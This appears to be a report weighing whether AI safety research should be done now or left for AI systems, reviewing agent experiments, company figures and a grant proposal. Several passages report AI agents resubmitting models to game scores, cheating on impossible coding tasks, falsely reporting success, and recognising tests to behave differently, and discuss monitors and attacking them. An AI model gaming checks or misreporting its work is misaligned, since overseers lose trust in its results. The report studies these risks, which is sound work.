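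Under the additive model, early work also keeps more of its value if AI systems have only a short time to contribute. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, which he calls quite optimistic. It assumes one year of research at three times the normal speed and one at ten times, with half the benefit lost to delays and other difficulties, which gives about six extra years' worth of research. If those two years begin five years from now and the field stays the same size, the total is 13 years' worth: five from before the speed-up, two from normal progress during it, and the six extra. People will have done nearly two-fifths of that total before the speed-up starts.

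Readers of the post on the two models found problems with the multiplicative model. One doubted that expert supervision would be scarce for long, and expected a shortage of ways to use powerful systems without risking a catastrophe. So he recommended working on oversight, which would help with everyone's research problems at once. Another suggested that the multiplier can apply to a negative number, since someone with a mistaken theory and a thousand AI assistants could do a great deal of work in the wrong direction.

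### Research that has a score

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could fix ten alignment failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to fix it in a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could also see what the other four had tried.

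The score combined three to five standard tests, called benchmarks, and was zero if the model failed to improve on any of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one benchmark from the agents. For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untreated model on this hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

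For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while no researcher could revise an idea after seeing how it performed.

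People's published research and varied tests seem to have helped the agents more than individual advice did. Across 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This seems to count against the multiplicative model, but every run drew on earlier human work through the survey and the benchmarks. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on an approach that people had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement instead of 29%, though they tried this only once. Agents that optimised for a single benchmark found fixes that didn't work elsewhere.

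The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in most of those an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt.

One experiment tested whether an AI system could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 didn't start from scratch, because the early version had already had some of that training.

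All these figures are a developer's own measurements. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which also made the agents and the monitor. Outsiders can check much of the work, because the authors released their code and benchmarks.

### Research that has no score

The same Claude model did badly on research questions that had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for analysing tables meets data unlike its training data. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI use and access to chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers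 would.

They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing environments. Their first ideas resembled the human authors' own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their AI credit unspent.

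AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later raised, but the agents added caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the research. Recognising when a fault requires a redesign is the kind of judgement that MATS's interviewees called research taste.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on one of the questions, so the problem wasn't specific to Claude. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ran the study, which makes it a useful check on their claims. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models, and those results should matter more to a funder deciding what to postpone until 2028.

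### OpenAI's research intern

Most everyday research falls between a benchmark and an open question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day a person worked.

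Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities.

These figures are also a developer's own measurements. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. Agent time is also a poor measure of output, since an agent can run all day without finding anything. The figures cover OpenAI's research as a whole, so they don't show how much faster its safety research has become.

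OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. If it works, it will do what AI systems failed to do for Kirgis and colleagues. But the date is a company's target, so a funder who postpones work because of it should have a plan in case the system is late.

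### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research might convince a company that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research are capable and none is trying to sabotage it. They call a task crisp if people can verify success, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if experts might reasonably disagree about the answer. The most worrying tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is reliably wrong.

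Safety research involves many judgement calls. Researchers can't give a model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to decide what safer tests imply about its behaviour. They also have to combine many findings into one estimate of risk. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of slipping past each of three tests. If the tests are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of passing all three. But if there is also a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets it through, its chance of passing all three is about 5%, which is about 50 times as high.

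Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find when AI systems do the research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, and agents with the same training will tend to make the same mistakes. Agents can also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as putting the word "scheming" in a test's file name, where the model under test can read it.

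This is an argument about future systems, and nobody has measured how often AI research would mislead people in this way, but some current behaviour gives it some support. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on an impossible task 29% of the time. People make errors too, and in most sciences someone later finds and corrects them, but a company that wrongly concludes its new system is safe may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

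Work on making AI more capable has fewer fuzzy tasks than safety research, because a developer can test whether a new model scores higher. AI systems may therefore speed up capability research before they speed up the hardest safety research. If people leave that safety research until AI systems can do it, it may come too late to prevent the danger.

### Spending $100 million on AI labour

Hobbhahn wants funders to prepare for this by promising very large grants for automated safety work. He thinks AI could become dangerous soon, and that funders can't spend enough in time by hiring people. His example has three stages:

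| Grant | AI use and compute | Staff and other costs | What the team must show first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | A credible plan, ideally with early results |
| $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | A measure of safety that improves as spending rises |
| $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | That the improvement continues with little sign of diminishing returns |

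The money would pay for AI systems to do research that people already know how to organise. For example, one group of agents could attack a monitoring system while another improved it. Other agents could search a model's internal workings for signs of harmful goals, and human experts would confirm the findings. Hobbhahn also lists theoretical alignment research but expects many early grants in this area to fail, because current models reason poorly about such questions.

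The proposal suits a field that is short of grantmakers, since one investigation could put $100 million to use. It would also give people a reason to develop plans that they now assume no funder would support. The early stages are fairly cheap tests, because the funder loses only $5 million if a team can't show by the end of the first grant that more spending helps.

The field may not have enough problems suitable for AI systems. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 per alignment failure, not counting chips and monitoring. At that price, $100 million would cover about 100,000 failures, and researchers have good benchmarks for far fewer. Harder problems would cost more each, but they are harder to score.

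Checking the agents' work could be the other obstacle. At $4 an hour, the $100 million would buy 25 million agent-hours. If an expert had to spend one hour checking every 1,000 agent-hours, the project would need about 12 experts for a year, and the $8 million for staff and other costs could pay for them. If an expert had to spend one hour on every 100 agent-hours, the project would need 125 experts, more than a tenth of the people McAleese counted in the whole field.

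A team could also improve its score on the chosen measure without improving safety. Hobbhahn accepts this risk and would end a programme if it happened, but that depends on someone noticing. He also has an interest in the proposal, because Apollo Research is building a monitoring product and he thinks companies should be able to receive the grants. An independent group could choose the measure and keep some of the tests secret, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmark.

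### What should people do now?

The following table sorts research by how much AI systems are likely to help and how soon people will need the results.

| Work | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions and writing detailed project plans | Now | AI agents have shown poor judgement about this, and can start at once on a good plan |
| Benchmarks, hidden tests and ways to catch cheating | Now | Nobody can safely use AI research without them |
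| Independent auditors and agreements with AI companies | Now | Trust and negotiation take time |
| Crop trials, pilot factories and secure buildings | Now | AI can't make plants grow or concrete set much faster |
| Theory that might turn a vague problem into a measurable one | Now | It makes later automation possible |
| Large software projects that nobody needs yet | Later | Coding is getting cheaper quickly |
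| Trying many fixes for a failure with good benchmarks | Leave to AI | Agents already do this cheaply |

The order matters within the first group too. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* points out that if a model can recognise a test and behave differently, researchers need a way to detect this before they rely on any test of its goals. Hobbhahn expects that AI systems as good as top human researchers will make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still wants people to do it, because each generation of AI could then start helping, as soon as it is ready, to make the next one safer.

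For a single project, a researcher can compare the hours it would take now with the hours it would take later. Waiting is better if

chance that AI does it in time > hours of her time later ÷ hours of her time now

The project with 40 hours of routine work would take her 50 hours if she did it now and 15 if she waited for AI help, so waiting is better if the chance of getting that help is above 30%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI systems will be capable enough in time, a 70% chance that she can use them for this project, and a 70% chance that she can trust the results. Multiplying these gives 39%, so she should wait. A theoretical project might still take 40 of its 50 hours with AI help, because most of the work is thinking. Waiting would then be better only if the chance were above 80%, so she should start that project now.

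The rule doesn't account for what people learn by doing research. If supervisors postponed all their engineering projects, they would save time now but have fewer experts to check the AI systems' work later. They could have junior researchers do a few of these projects as training and leave the rest for AI systems.

### Can AI systems finish what people start?

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) argues that long projects can still be worthwhile if transformative AI is expected soon, because AI systems could complete unfinished work. Even a very incomplete theory would give people something specific to ask the systems to develop. Without one, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement. Vladimir_Nesov thinks this applies especially to abstract work on how rational agents make decisions, which might otherwise take people decades to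 make useful.

A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, accepted that such research keeps some of its value when timelines are short, but guessed that it still becomes ten times less useful. He wasn't confident that current theories point in the right direction, and AI systems that started from a bad theory could entrench its mistakes. Researchers could also have spent the time on the safety of existing systems or on policy.

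The size of that reduction matters most to people who are sure that AI will arrive first. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it arrives before a ten-year project ends. If an unfinished project is worthless, the project keeps 60% of its expected value. It keeps 64% if AI systems can recover a tenth of the lost value, and 80% if they can recover half. For someone certain that AI will arrive first, the case for starting the project depends entirely on how much AI systems can recover.

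People would also struggle most to check what AI systems had done with abstract theory. A project is a better candidate if its later stages produce something testable, such as a proof that software can verify or a prediction about how a model will behave. Data on slow processes would be useful too. Another commenter, avturchin, gave ageing research as an example. AI might analyse the measurements very quickly, but only if somebody had spent years collecting them.

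### Who will decide what the systems work on?

An AI system can finish a project only if someone assigns it. In the comments on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nikola Jurkovic argued that AI companies' leaders will decide what their systems work on, so research they don't respect will probably make no progress. He advised researchers to build credibility with the companies, partly because the companies may hire outside experts to supervise large numbers of agents.

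Another commenter, johnswentworth, disagreed, arguing that several companies sell access to models close to the best available, and that as long as one of them continues, researchers elsewhere can use those models for whatever they like. Lucas Teixeira replied that companies would still have far more compute. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models once these became useful for cyberattacks or more profitable to keep, and that a 90-day lead could become a very large gap if progress sped up. Since that exchange in April 2025, Anthropic has kept at least one of its most capable models for internal use, though outsiders can still do a great deal with the models on sale.

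Companies also quickly find other uses for freed compute. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the compute used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used the freed compute for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Freed chips won't go to safety research unless someone has already arranged it.

People outside AI companies may have little influence by the time AI systems can do most research. Hobbhahn thinks a period of three months to three years could largely determine how AI turns out. During that period, a company in a close race would have strong reasons to use its AI systems to develop the next model, and it would no longer need to please human researchers. He suggests that companies use each new system for safety work first and give trusted outside groups early access for defensive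 research. Funders and governments would have to negotiate such terms well before that period begins, while companies still depend on human researchers who could leave.
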